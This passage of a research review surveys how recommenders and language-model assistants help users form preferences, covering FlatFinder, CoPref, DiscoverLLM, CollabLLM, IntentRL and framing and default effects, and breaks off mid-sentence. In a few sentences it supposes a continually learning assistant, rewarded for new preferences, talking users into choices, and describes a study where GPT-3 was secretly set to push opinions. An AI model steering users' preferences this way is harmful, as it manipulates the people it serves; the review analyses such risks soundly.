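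Example-critiquing has done well in comparisons with ordinary search tools. *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani et al., 2006) reports that example-critiquing gave almost three times the decision accuracy of form-filling, for slightly more effort. Pu and Kumar had 22 people at a Swiss university look for flats with both an example-critiquing tool and a list they could sort by one feature at a time. The two worked about equally well for finding a flat they liked. When people had to find a closer or bigger flat while giving up only one other advantage, they made far more mistakes with the list.

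Who makes the criticisms also seems to matter. *Evaluating critiquing-based recommender agents* (2006) compares a tool that lets users compose their own criticisms with one that offers ready-made criticisms to choose from. People made more accurate decisions with less mental effort when they composed their own.

### Suggesting what the user has not mentioned

The basic cycle can stop too soon if all the displayed options have the same drawback. Viappiani and colleagues imagine someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. All the best matches weigh about three kilograms, so the buyer, anchored on these options, may never think to ask for a lighter one.

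The system can avoid this by adding a few *suggestions* to the best matches, but choosing them is hard. Suppose the student has mentioned only rent, and flat 1 is on the screen. The system could suggest an extreme, such as flat 6, which is only two minutes from the university. But flat 6 costs 700 francs and is furnished, so it makes living nearby look more expensive than it needs to be. Flat 5, which differs from flat 1 in every respect, isn't much better, because flat 3 is also an unfurnished apartment and costs less.

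Viappiani and colleagues instead suggest options that are not the best now but would have a good chance of becoming the best if the user stated one more preference. They work out this chance using *dominance*, where one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. When the student has mentioned only rent, every cheaper flat dominates every more expensive one. A new preference can stop a flat from being dominated only if the flat does better on it than all the flats that dominate it, and no worse than any flat with the same rent.

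Flats 1 and 2 dominate flat 4. Both are furnished rooms, 17 and 32 minutes away. The calculation assumes a 50% chance that the student has a preference about each remaining feature, then estimates the chance that such a preference would favour flat 4:

- **Furniture.** She is equally likely to want a furnished or an unfurnished flat, so the chance is 0.5.
- **Distance.** Flat 4 is 12 minutes closer than flat 1, and distances on the list span 30 minutes. A maximum distance chosen at random therefore has a 12/30, or 0.4, chance of separating them. The method halves this to 0.2, because it gives equal weight to the possibility that she wants to live further away.
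- **Type.** The worked example uses 0.5.

Multiplying each figure by the 50% chance that she has a preference gives 0.25, 0.1 and 0.25. The chance that at least one new preference would favour flat 4 is

1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.49

Flat 3 scores 0.45, flat 2 scores 0.13, flat 6 scores 0.03, and flats 5 and 7 score zero. The system therefore suggests flat 4, and the student can see that 200 francs more would get her an unfurnished place five minutes from the university. The example is slightly inconsistent with the paper's own formula, which gives a chance of 1/3 for a preference among three types. Using 1/3 lowers the top two scores to 0.44 and 0.39 but doesn't change the ranking.

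When there is room for several suggestions, the method adds them one at a time, each time choosing the option that most increases the chance that at least one suggestion in the set will become best. This makes the system less likely to use every suggestion to show the same feature.

In simulations with 200 options and nine preferences, these suggestions uncovered 91% to 93% of the preferences, compared with 54% for a varied set, 22% for extreme examples and 5% for random options. However, the simulated users always stated a hidden preference when it would make a suggestion the best option, as the method assumes. Real users might not notice this, or might not bother to state the preference.

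### Testing the suggestions on people

Viappiani and colleagues built the method into FlatFinder, a website for student housing. In an online trial with 63 active users, people who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for people who didn't. Both groups went through about three rounds.

A supervised study with 40 people, mostly undergraduates, measured whether suggestions helped people make better choices. Each person searched for a flat twice, once with a version of the search tool that showed the six best matches and once with a version that showed three matches and three suggestions. One group used the version without suggestions first, and the other used it second. Afterwards, everyone reviewed all 100 flats and picked the one they thought was best. Decision accuracy for each version was the percentage of people who had chosen their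 best flat when using it.

| Order | Accuracy in first search | Accuracy in second search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version, then suggestions | 45% | 80% |
| Suggestions, then plain version | 72% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, suggestions improve people's chance of finding their preferred option "by up to 78%". This is a relative gain. Accuracy in the first group rose from 45% to 80%, an increase of 35 percentage points.

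That group was also searching for the second time when it saw the suggestions. Practice probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because the other group did slightly worse on its second search, although it had started from a higher level. Comparing only the first searches removes any practice effect, and the difference there is 27 points, from 45% to 72%. With only about twenty people in each group, a fair part of that could be luck. The second group's figures, 72% and 67%, don't match whole numbers of people out of 20. They would fit 13 and 12 out of 18, so the analysis may have left two people out.

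People stated more preferences when they saw suggestions, 5.8 on average compared with 4.8. Among those who missed their best flat in the first search, 83% found it in the second if they had stated more preferences than before, compared with 45% if they hadn't. This fits the idea that suggestions work by reminding people of what matters to them, but a test of whether the extra preferences explained the improvement in accuracy was inconclusive. The version with suggestions seemed more productive to 22 people, while 13 preferred the one with more matches.

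For the hiker, this method could handle ankle support well. If the hiker has asked for something cheap and light, the best match may be a low shoe. A high boot would then be a good suggestion because it would become the best match if the hiker cared about ankle support. A boot with deep lugs could be a good suggestion for the same reason, but the hiker may not know what the chunky sole is for.

### When the user needs an explanation

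*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) includes this difference in CoPref, a model of how users come to know their preferences. CoPref uses three categories from information economics, which sorts product features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them. The right-hand column illustrates each category with boots.

| Category | What the user needs | For the hiker |
|---|---|---|
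| Search feature | Only a question | Price |
| Experience feature | To see real options | Collar height |
| Credence feature | Technical knowledge | Lug depth |

At each point in the conversation, CoPref keeps a set S of the features that the user can judge. This set starts small. After each message from the assistant, the model adds every feature that the message covers with a suitable move:

S after the message = S before it ∪ {features f covered by a move m, where the category of f is in U(m)}

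U(m) stands for the categories that a move can unlock:

- U(question) = {search}
- U(example) = {search, experience}
- U(explanation) = {search, credence}

If the assistant asks a hiker about price, collar height and lug depth in one message, only price enters S, the set of features the hiker can use to choose from the assistant's final recommendations. If the assistant then shows a low shoe next to a high boot and describes their collars, collar height enters too. Lug depth enters only once the assistant explains what lugs do, no matter how many soles the hiker has looked at. Without it, the hiker may be unable to tell the right boots from a similar pair, even when the assistant has found the right ones.

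This gives an assistant a reason to explain things the user hasn't asked about. Saracay and colleagues tested five language models in CoShop, a shopping benchmark built on CoPref, and none volunteered explanations of technical features.

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies how people learn. In the model, one suitable move is always enough, and users never forget or revise a preference. A real hiker might look at two soles, ask how they differ, and want to see them again after hearing the explanation. DiscoverLLM, a related approach, arranges preferences in a hierarchy instead of sorting them by the move they require.

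A more important simplification is that CoPref gives each user a target item from the start. When a feature enters S, the user's preference matches the target's value. If the target boots have deep lugs, the hiker will want deep lugs after any explanation, even one emphasizing how clumsy they feel on pavement. Saracay and colleagues describe this process as constructing preferences, but in the model the assistant can only affect when users learn what they want and cannot change their eventual preferences. This suits an overlooked preference quite well, but it leaves out the main difficulty with an unformed one, which is that different explanations can lead the same person to different answers.

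### The sweater study

To check the model against real people, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. Seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. Everyone used an online form that covered the same ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. For each feature, participants could type a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and could then type a preference or say they didn't care.

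All 25 participants asked for help with at least one feature. Eleven (44%) asked for both examples and explanations, and the other 14 asked for only one of the two. Participants stated a preference after 85% of their requests for examples and 75% of their requests for explanations.

Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. Users rarely asked for explanations, and their requests were mostly about a few features, such as shoulder style and whether the sweater had a belt or tie. An assistant can therefore reasonably guess which features need explaining, but it can't rely on one list for all users.

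The study is good evidence that people without much expertise often want something other than a question, but much weaker evidence that the help gave them a preference. Any text participants typed after receiving help counted as a preference, so "crew neck, I guess" counted as much as a firm view. Nobody checked whether the preference lasted or affected which sweater they would pick. There was also no comparison group that was asked the same question twice without help, and some people in such a group might also have typed an answer the second time.

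However, the results could also undercount how often examples helped, because "I don't care" counted as a settled preference when participants chose it straight away but not when they chose it after seeing examples. Someone who looks at five shoulder styles and decides they are all fine has learned something, and an assistant could safely stop asking.

The figures of 85% and 75% don't show that examples work better than explanations either, because participants chose which to request and probably requested them for different features. A more convincing test would be to assign participants examples or explanations at random, then ask them a few days later to choose between two sweaters that differ only in the feature they got help with.

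### Options that are too alike or too many

An assistant that writes its own examples may have trouble making them different enough. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated requests to the same language model tend to produce similar results, so a tool has to create variety deliberately. *FocusGen* (2026) similarly criticizes existing design tools because they often derive alternatives from the user's own description, which keeps the user within the original idea. It instead simulates an audience of different people whose feedback may contradict that idea.

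The wording of a prompt can make a model's ideas more varied. In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 for poster ideas. The ideas were more varied when they told the model to draw on distant fields, such as mythology and internet culture, than when they only asked it to be creative and diverse.

Variety can also make a choice harder to interpret. If the assistant shows the hiker a cheap grey low shoe and an expensive red high boot, a preference for the shoe could be about price, colour or height. To find out about height, the assistant should show two pairs that differ in height but are otherwise as similar as possible. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests the reverse for teaching designers what makes a design work, keeping its core elements the same while varying its appearance. Similarly, showing three high boots in different colours would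 help the hiker see that the examples are meant to illustrate height.

Showing more options can give users too much to take in. The extreme-example method needs two examples per feature, so a catalogue with ten features could require twenty. FlatFinder showed only six flats at a time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one tool presented alternative directions for an app before drawing any screens, with three questions and four possible answers to each. Some participants complained about the number of options, and others found the text on the cards too dense. Eleven said it was hard to take in a design at a glance, partly because an app has many screens.

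Boots are easier to compare because one photograph and a few facts may be enough. Wen and colleagues found that short cards with a small picture helped with posters too. Nine of their 24 participants said the cards made ideas easy to scan and compare, and one said that in ChatGPT the different ideas were "kind of lost in the text".

### Getting stuck on a polished draft

Showing a single finished result risks a different problem, *design fixation*, which is the tendency to stick to an existing idea, often without realising it, and so explore fewer alternatives. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, illustrate it with a team planning greener transport for a city. Someone proposes electric buses, and the team spends an hour on other electric vehicles until a latecomer asks about bicycles.

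In experiments by Jansson and Smith, some designers saw an example solution along with the problem and others saw only the problem. Both groups produced about as many designs, but those who saw the example produced designs more like it.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested whether an AI image generator would help people break away from an example. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design a sample chatbot character with 14 distinctive features, then asked them to sketch as many different characters as they could in 20 minutes. One third had no further help, one third could use Google's image search, and one third could use the 2023 version of the image generator Midjourney.

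The generator made fixation worse. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical sketch repeated about a quarter of the sample's features when people had no help, and about a third when they used either Midjourney or image search. Because the results for the two tools were similar, AI may not be the main cause, and looking at more pictures may have been enough. People who used Midjourney also tended to produce fewer and less varied sketches, but the evidence for this was weaker. Some moved away from the sample but became fixated on Midjourney's images instead, which the researchers call "fixation displacement".

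Fixating on an early design can stop people from forming the preferences that matter most. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some participants who were immediately given one polished app design adjusted its colours and fonts, even though they knew they should be considering how the app would work. Participants gave higher ratings for having considered ideas they would not have thought of alone when they used the tool that showed alternatives first (a median of 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4). Ten said that seeing alternatives challenged their assumptions.

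The same tool also produced rough-looking drafts, but they scored no better than the polished ones for helping people focus on the main concepts, with a median of 5 for both. Participants thought polished drafts suited their stage of work better and were easier to show to colleagues, and one called the rough version "uninspiring". Because the tools differed in several ways at once, the study can't isolate the effect of roughness, but the benefit seems to have come from seeing alternatives.

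Wen and colleagues' system, HAICo, still produces polished images, but it first shows a grid of ideas and generates a full image only after the user picks one. The 24 participants, none of them formally trained in art or design, made one set of posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT. They explored an average of 2.9 distinct ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT. Raters judged the HAICo posters more original, at 3.2 out of 5 compared with 2.4, but the two sets did not differ reliably in usefulness. HAICo also handles revisions differently from ChatGPT, which may have contributed to the results.

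Originality matters more in a poster than in a pair of boots, so the more relevant finding for an assistant is that participants didn't always know what they wanted at the start, and 13 said the ideas helped them get going. Five said they would still use ChatGPT when they had a clear picture in mind. This division seems sensible for other tasks too. When the user knows what they want, the assistant can produce a draft for them to correct. Otherwise, it should first show a few short descriptions of different approaches.

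The assistant should also be careful about what it infers from the user's reaction to a draft. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), a study in which people designed health displays with generative AI, warns researchers against treating the results as straightforward evidence of what users prefer, because the model contributed to them. If the hiker accepts a packing list that includes trekking poles, the assistant should record that the poles came from its own draft, not that the hiker prefers them, and ask about them before buying any.

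## Training language models to help users form a goal

If a hiker types "write me a packing list for a week in the mountains", most language models will write the list. They could instead sketch three short versions, for a light pack, for bad weather and for comfort in camp, and ask which one the hiker prefers. They don't, partly because of how developers train them.

### Why training favours a finished answer

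In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same message, and a second model learns to score replies by predicting which ones people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Each score usually covers a single reply, so a complete packing list, for example, looks more helpful than a question, even if it is the wrong list for the user.

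Suppose the list scores 0.5 as it stands and 0.6 after the hiker corrects it. A question about the weather scores 0 because it contains no list, but the hiker's answer leads to a list that scores 0.9. If only the reply is scored, the list scores higher, 0.5 to 0. The question scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6, if the score covers the whole conversation and subtracts 0.1 for the trouble of answering.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train models on the whole conversation. Their program simulates several ways the conversation might continue after a reply, with a language model playing the user, and averages the results:

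Reward for a reply = average of R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

R* is a score for how well the result meets the user's goal, plus another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computation, so the program simulates only the next few turns.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply asks what the user needs. A judge of helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the other reply contained no code. When the replies were scored using simulated continuations of the conversation, the question scored much higher than the code.

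One trained version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the untrained model instructed to ask questions. On coding tasks the figures were 13% and 11%. Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowdworkers each write a short document with one of three assistants. They report that satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and that participants spent 10.4% less time. One participant liked CollabLLM's way of "making you think of things you never thought of".

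The simulated user has a complete goal from the start. In the writing task, the goal comes from a published article, so the simulator can infer an answer from it when asked about tone. An assistant trained with such users learns that its questions get useful answers, even about details such as a boot's tread depth, on which a real hiker may have no opinion.

### A simulated user who starts out vague

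Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, train assistants with a simulated user who can't yet say most of what it wants. They build this user from an existing story, article or drawing:

1. A language model lists the specific requirements that the piece meets, such as "includes a tabby cat".
2. It makes them more general in stages, for example from "tabby cat" to "cat" to "pet".
3. It arranges the results in trees, with the general requirements at the top. Subject, tone and structure might each have a tree.
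4. It writes an opening request that mentions only a few of the top-level requirements.

On average, a piece produces five or six trees with about 27 requirements in total. Crowdworkers checked 314 of the pairs that link a general requirement to a more specific one below it. They judged that 86% of the pairs concerned the same aspect of the piece, and that in 85% of those the lower requirement was meaningfully more specific.

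Every requirement is discovered, emerging or undiscovered, and its state limits what the simulated user can say. If "cat" is discovered, the user can ask for a cat. If it is emerging, the user can only give a hint such as "maybe a smaller animal?" If it is undiscovered, the user can only say that something about the animal feels wrong.

After each reply, a language model checks the first tree that still has undiscovered requirements. A requirement counts as discovered if a draft satisfies it or a question directly addresses it, and the model then checks the more specific requirements below it. When the reply contains several options, only one needs to match.

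Near misses, such as a dog when the tree has "cat", also count. Each requirement starts with a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss is worth 0.25. If the near misses in a reply add up to more than the threshold, the requirement moves up one state and the threshold resets. Otherwise, the program subtracts their total from the threshold, so later near misses have more effect.

The reward for a reply is

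newly discovered requirements − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

where a token is a word or part of a word. Replies of up to 250 tokens carry no penalty, and the penalty never exceeds 1. In one later stage of training, the allowance is 500 tokens.

### One conversation and its reward

Suppose a tree has "includes an animal" at the top and "includes a pet" below it, with "includes a cat" and "set indoors" below that. The user asks for a poem with an animal, so only the top requirement is discovered. The threshold for "pet" is 0.6. The replies and their lengths are illustrative.

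| Assistant's reply | Tokens | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what kind of animal | 20 | None, because the question doesn't mention pets | 0 |
| Writes a poem about a wild wolf | 400 | One near miss lowers the threshold for "pet" to 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Offers openings about a farm cow and a zoo lion | 200 | Two near misses, worth 0.5, make "pet" emerging | 0 |
| Offers openings about a dog in a park, a cat on a sofa and a parrot on a ship | 350 | "Pet", "cat" and "indoors" become discovered | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 |

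After the cow and the lion, the user might say "maybe something closer to home?" After the last reply, the user can ask for the indoor cat. The four rewards add up to 2.75.

The cow and the lion add nothing to the reward, even though they help the user, because the formula counts only discovered requirements. Unlike CollabLLM's reward, it also does not account for later turns in the conversation.

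The assistant could have earned 3 immediately by asking, "Would you like a pet cat, indoors?" In this simulator, mentioning a possibility works as well as showing it. A simulated hiker would form a view about deep lugs as soon as the assistant asked about them, whereas CoPref would require an explanation first.

### Results by task

To create training examples, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reply at each turn without special instructions and GPT-4.1 reply with instructions to explore. The reply with the higher reward became the good example. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to imitate the good replies, then to prefer them to the worse ones. Qwen also had a final round of training, in which it generated several replies and learned from their rewards.

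They tested the models on 100 new pieces per task, with five turns per conversation. The table shows the percentage of requirements discovered, excluding those that every model discovered and those that none did.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, told to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
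| CollabLLM (also based on Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, imitation and preference training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, told to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, all three stages | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

The paper's abstract reports "over 10% higher task performance", which is a relative gain. For Llama in creative writing, 11% means 4.2 percentage points.

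Discovering more requirements didn't always lead to a better final piece. In creative writing, the fully trained Llama's final stories satisfied 28.4% of the most specific requirements, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. A version that had only learned to imitate good replies uncovered slightly fewer requirements but satisfied 33.4%. In drawing, full training raised the share satisfied from 32.5% to 37.0%.

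In technical writing, the trained Llama discovered no more than the untrained one, though it used 11% fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that these articles share conventions that a draft has to satisfy first, and the trained model varied those conventions too. The training examples fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1's exploratory reply had the higher reward in 73% of creative-writing turns but only 54% of technical-writing turns. A conventional first draft is a good guess when most pieces of a kind look alike. Qwen still gained about seven points in technical writing, so improvement on this task is possible.

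Llama's scores fell when it was told to help users discover what they wanted, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. CollabLLM had the same problem, since its training had mainly taught it to ask questions. Qwen, given the same instructions as Llama, offered concrete options and did better in creative writing.

The simulator's rules guarantee much of this result, because the simulated user never discovers a requirement from a general question. Real people can often respond more usefully to such questions, as Li and colleagues' participants did when GPT-4 asked them open-ended questions about their reading. The result therefore applies to users who have nothing to report yet, and the simulation can't show how common those users are.

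The most successful models alternated between widening the user's choices and narrowing them. Kim and colleagues classified each of Qwen's turns in creative writing as offering several possibilities or just one, then looked at sequences of three turns. The untrained model offered just one possibility in all three turns of 91% of sequences. After imitation training alone, it offered several possibilities in all three turns of 43% of sequences. The version with the highest discovery score had the most balanced mix of the two kinds of turn.

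The trees help explain why. Offering several animals can help a user settle on a cat, but offering more animals after that doesn't help. Reacting to a draft about a cat may then lead the user to realise that the cat should be indoors. In one test conversation, a user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who is really the chief executive, but was unsure about the setting. Untrained Qwen kept revising small details of its draft. The trained version offered three different directions, which led the user to a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology, and then worked both into the story.

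The gains don't depend on one particular simulator model. The trained Llama stayed 2.8 to 4.4 points ahead of the best alternative when the researchers replaced the simulator model, let the simulated user consider all the trees at once, or tripled the effect of near misses, though all these versions used the same kind of tree. The trained Llama also outperformed CollabLLM on a version of CollabLLM's document task, in which the user has a fixed goal, so learning to offer options doesn't seem to have made it worse at ordinary clarification.

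### The study with 75 people

Kim and colleagues also had 75 crowdworkers write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: untrained Qwen, Qwen instructed to help users discover what they want, or a trained Qwen. Participants exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Among users of the trained model, 84% gave a rating of 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions.

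These percentages fit three groups of 25, with 21, 20 and 18 people giving high ratings. If so, the trained model received only one more high rating than the untrained one. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 17 points in favour of the untrained model to 25 points in favour of the trained one. The 12-point difference from the model with instructions could also easily be due to chance. A study would need about 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point difference, and about 180 per group for a 12-point difference.

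Users of the trained model were also more satisfied after just three turns. Some said that it "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs", while others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". Satisfaction is an indirect measure of whether someone has formed a goal, because a person can enjoy writing a poem with an assistant without getting a clearer idea of what they wanted from the poem.

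### Preferences that only accumulate

DiscoverLLM's simulated users never change their minds about a requirement once they have discovered it. To see whether real people behave this way, Kim and colleagues looked for reversals in the 75 conversations from their study. They found four (5%), including a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality" and one from free verse to rhyme.

The researchers checked only the possible reversals that a language model flagged, so the count leaves out any that the model missed. Even if it missed none, the true rate for tasks like these could plausibly be between 2% and 13%.

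The tasks were also unlikely to produce many reversals of preference. The average session took 15 minutes, participants chose a topic from a list, and the result didn't affect them afterward. A hiker with a month to prepare may try on boots in a shop, see a new forecast or switch to a drier route, any of which could reverse an earlier preference. DiscoverLLM also leaves out such outside influences, since its users learn only from the assistant's replies.

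Kim and colleagues argue that allowing reversals would only make the task harder, and that it is already hard for models. Reversals would probably lower scores, but an assistant trained without reversals gets no practice in dropping a requirement the user no longer wants.

Like CoPref, the simulator suits overlooked preferences better than unformed ones, because it assumes that the assistant can reveal only what the user is already disposed to want. If the tree specifies "cat", even an excellent poem about a dog will never make the simulated user want a dog. Kim and colleagues say that they model how people discover preferences, not how they construct them, and that people with no initial direction would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

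A real user might have been equally happy with a poem about a dog, but in training that poem counts as a near miss. Training also can't teach the assistant to avoid steering people, because nothing the assistant says can change what the simulated user would eventually want.

### Questions before a long research task

A vague request is more of a problem when the assistant will work for half an hour before showing anything. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask users questions before a separate research agent searches the web and writes a report.

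The researchers began with 50 detailed research requests. A language model removed the explicit constraints from each one and kept them as "shallow" intents. It then used the rubric for grading the finished report to extract "deep" intents, which are preferences about focus or perspective that a web search couldn't supply. The researchers turned these into multiple-choice questions and linked follow-up questions to the ones they depend on. By varying the answers and the path through the questions, they produced 2,347 dialogue turns for training.

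The model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from these written dialogues and from conversations with a simulated user that objects to repeated or irrelevant questions. The reward for an acceptable question is

2 × similarity to a hidden intent + format score

The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. A single question with a similarity of 0.7 earns 2.4. The first time the model repeats itself, it gets −3 if it asks only one question, and the penalty grows with each repetition.

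On 50 new tasks, about 36% of IntentRL's questions matched a hidden intent, and together they covered 27% of the intents. (The paper swaps the definitions of these two measures, but its analysis uses them this way.) The figures were 21% and 18% for the best competing method, and 11% and 7% for the questions built into OpenAI's research product. Compared with asking no questions, IntentRL raised the finished reports' scores by 2.7 to 8.2 points, depending on the research agent.

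Part of that gain comes from the test's design. The deep intents are taken from the rubrics used to grade the reports, so a good question can reveal some of the grading criteria. On a second benchmark, with tasks from largely different fields, report quality rose by only 1.7 to 2.9 points, and CollabLLM's questions did slightly better than IntentRL's with two of the four agents.

Reports were best after nine rounds of questions and worse after twelve. Nine rounds is a lot to ask of a person, though it is more reasonable before a half-hour task than before a quick answer. Luo and colleagues tested only simulated users, whose intents stay fixed. A real user who is new to a subject may not know whether they care more about its market or its technology, and might choose better after reading a one-page overview.

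### Real users and changing goals

Training with simulated users can help real people who have a definite goal. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a model for recovering them through questions. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. These users could look at the image when answering questions, so the study did not test whether an assistant can help someone form a goal.

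*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) used simulated shoppers who start vague and become more specific. A shopper who will eventually want a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy." Reinforcement learning helped a small Qwen model identify the right product out of 15 options 23.6% of the time, up from 15.2%. It also cut the proportion of conversations in which the model was confident but wrong from 53% to 19%, which matters when the next step is a purchase.

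On five products, with simulated shoppers who gave more detail at the start, human assistants identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best untrained model and 27.5% for the trained Qwen. When language models read the human assistants' conversations and made the final guess themselves, the typical model's accuracy roughly doubled, to 49.5%. The models could interpret a good conversation but were poor at conducting one. However, the shopper's target never changes, and Dai and colleagues list genuine uncertainty and drifting preferences among the things their simulator can't capture. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), a later training method, also gives the user a set of requirements that the assistant has to uncover.

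The choice of simulated user affects whether training helps real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. After training with a language model told to play a user, the assistant won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no better than chance. After training with a simulator trained on real users' messages, it won 58%. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains its simulated user on human conversations before using it to train an agent. CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM both rely on language models playing users, although DiscoverLLM's rules limit what those users can say.

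Other researchers have built simulated users who do change their minds, though mainly to test assistants. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) schedules revisions and changes of task during a conversation but always ends at a preset intent. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) schedules edits to a list of goals. In one of its tests, agents scored lower when the goals changed, but not when the user restated the complete final goal in the closing turns. An assistant could similarly summarise the current goal and ask the user to correct it before acting. Both simulations schedule the changes in advance, so neither covers a user who changes their mind because of something the assistant said.

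Conversations with real users include such changes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on people's past conversations and the feedback they gave in their own words, such as a complaint about a reply. The training data was fixed, so it can't show how a user would have responded to options the assistant never offered. The paper predicts larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users. Such a model could offer options and observe how people respond. But if it were rewarded for the number of new preferences people expressed, it would get the same reward for talking a hiker into deep lugs as for helping the hiker decide whether to want them.

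## How the dialogue changes what the user wants

If the hiker forms a preference about tread during the conversation, the assistant's questions and examples, and their order, help shape it. The hiker may end up happy with either deep or shallow lugs, depending on the conversation, so their later agreement is weak evidence that the assistant found the right goal.

When a hiker says they are happy with a tread, that is weak evidence that they would choose it after a fair comparison. Suppose the assistant is 50% sure that they would. If hikers say "yes" 90% of the time when the assistant has found the tread they would choose, and 85% of the time when it has talked them into the other one, a "yes" raises the probability only to 51%. A "yes" is stronger evidence about a budget, because the hiker already has one. If hikers accept a correct figure 90% of the time and a wrong one only 5% of the time,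 a "yes" raises the probability from 50% to 95%.

Choosing something can also strengthen the preference for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, and that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. For example, a hiker who had no view about lugs last week may sincerely prefer deep ones after choosing them.

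### The order and wording of questions

*Query theory*, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, is one explanation of why order matters. According to the theory, people construct a preference by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why wouldn't I?" They answer the first question most fully, partly because their attention runs out and partly because the first set of reasons makes opposing ones harder to think of.

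The three researchers applied this to people's well-known tendency to demand more money for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. They had owners and buyers list their thoughts while setting a price, and scored the order of those thoughts from −1 (all the reasons against having the object came first) to 1 (all the reasons for it came first). Owners scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the question they would normally consider second, the gap in prices shrank or disappeared.

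Later experiments, in 27 papers, mostly support the theory. Describing the same decision in different ways shifted choices by an average of 0.92 standard deviations (*d*), which is a large effect. When researchers also controlled the order in which people considered their reasons, the effect fell to 0.39, so order seems to account for a good part of it but not all. An assistant that asks "What worries you about a heavy boot?" before "What would you like about one?" may therefore get a less favorable answer than one that asks them in the opposite order.

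The wording of a question or an outcome matters too, an effect known as *framing*. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than how many died, although the figures were equivalent. Even a single word can change people's answers. In *"Selling" Value*, the median price people wanted for a set of pens was $6.00 when the question used the word "sell" and $5.00 when it used "take". The two groups liked the pens equally, and their estimates of the market price did not differ reliably. Whether people estimated the market price before or after naming their own price made no difference, so not every change of order has an effect.

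### Defaults

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. In 2003, Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new American state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. According to Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to donate, and 82% when it was to donate. The choice was hypothetical, which may have made it easier to go along with either default.

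Defaults also affect choices between options that people know nothing about. In *Loss aversion, the endowment effect, and gain-loss framing shape preferences*, participants could learn either three or four trivia facts, without knowing what the facts were. Of those told they were "on course" to learn the three-fact bundle, 68% stayed with it, even though most people ought to take four. A smaller share chose three facts when both bundles were offered without a default.

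Columbia Business School summarises a review of 58 such experiments, with 73,675 participants in all. With two options, people chose the preselected one about 27% more often on average. But White (2021) points out in *The Limits of Defaults* that many studies found no effect or the opposite one, and that almost all the variation among the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance (the I² statistic was 98%).

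If the system puts a pair of boots in a hiker's basket and lets the hiker object, it saves a question, and the choice is easy to undo. But it also makes that pair the default. This probably matters little to a hiker with firm views, but for one who has no opinion about tread, the default may determine which pair they choose.

### Suggestions while a person writes

Many people now draft their requests and messages with software that suggests how to finish their sentences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested how such suggestions affect people's opinions. Its 1,506 participants were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it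 is bad.

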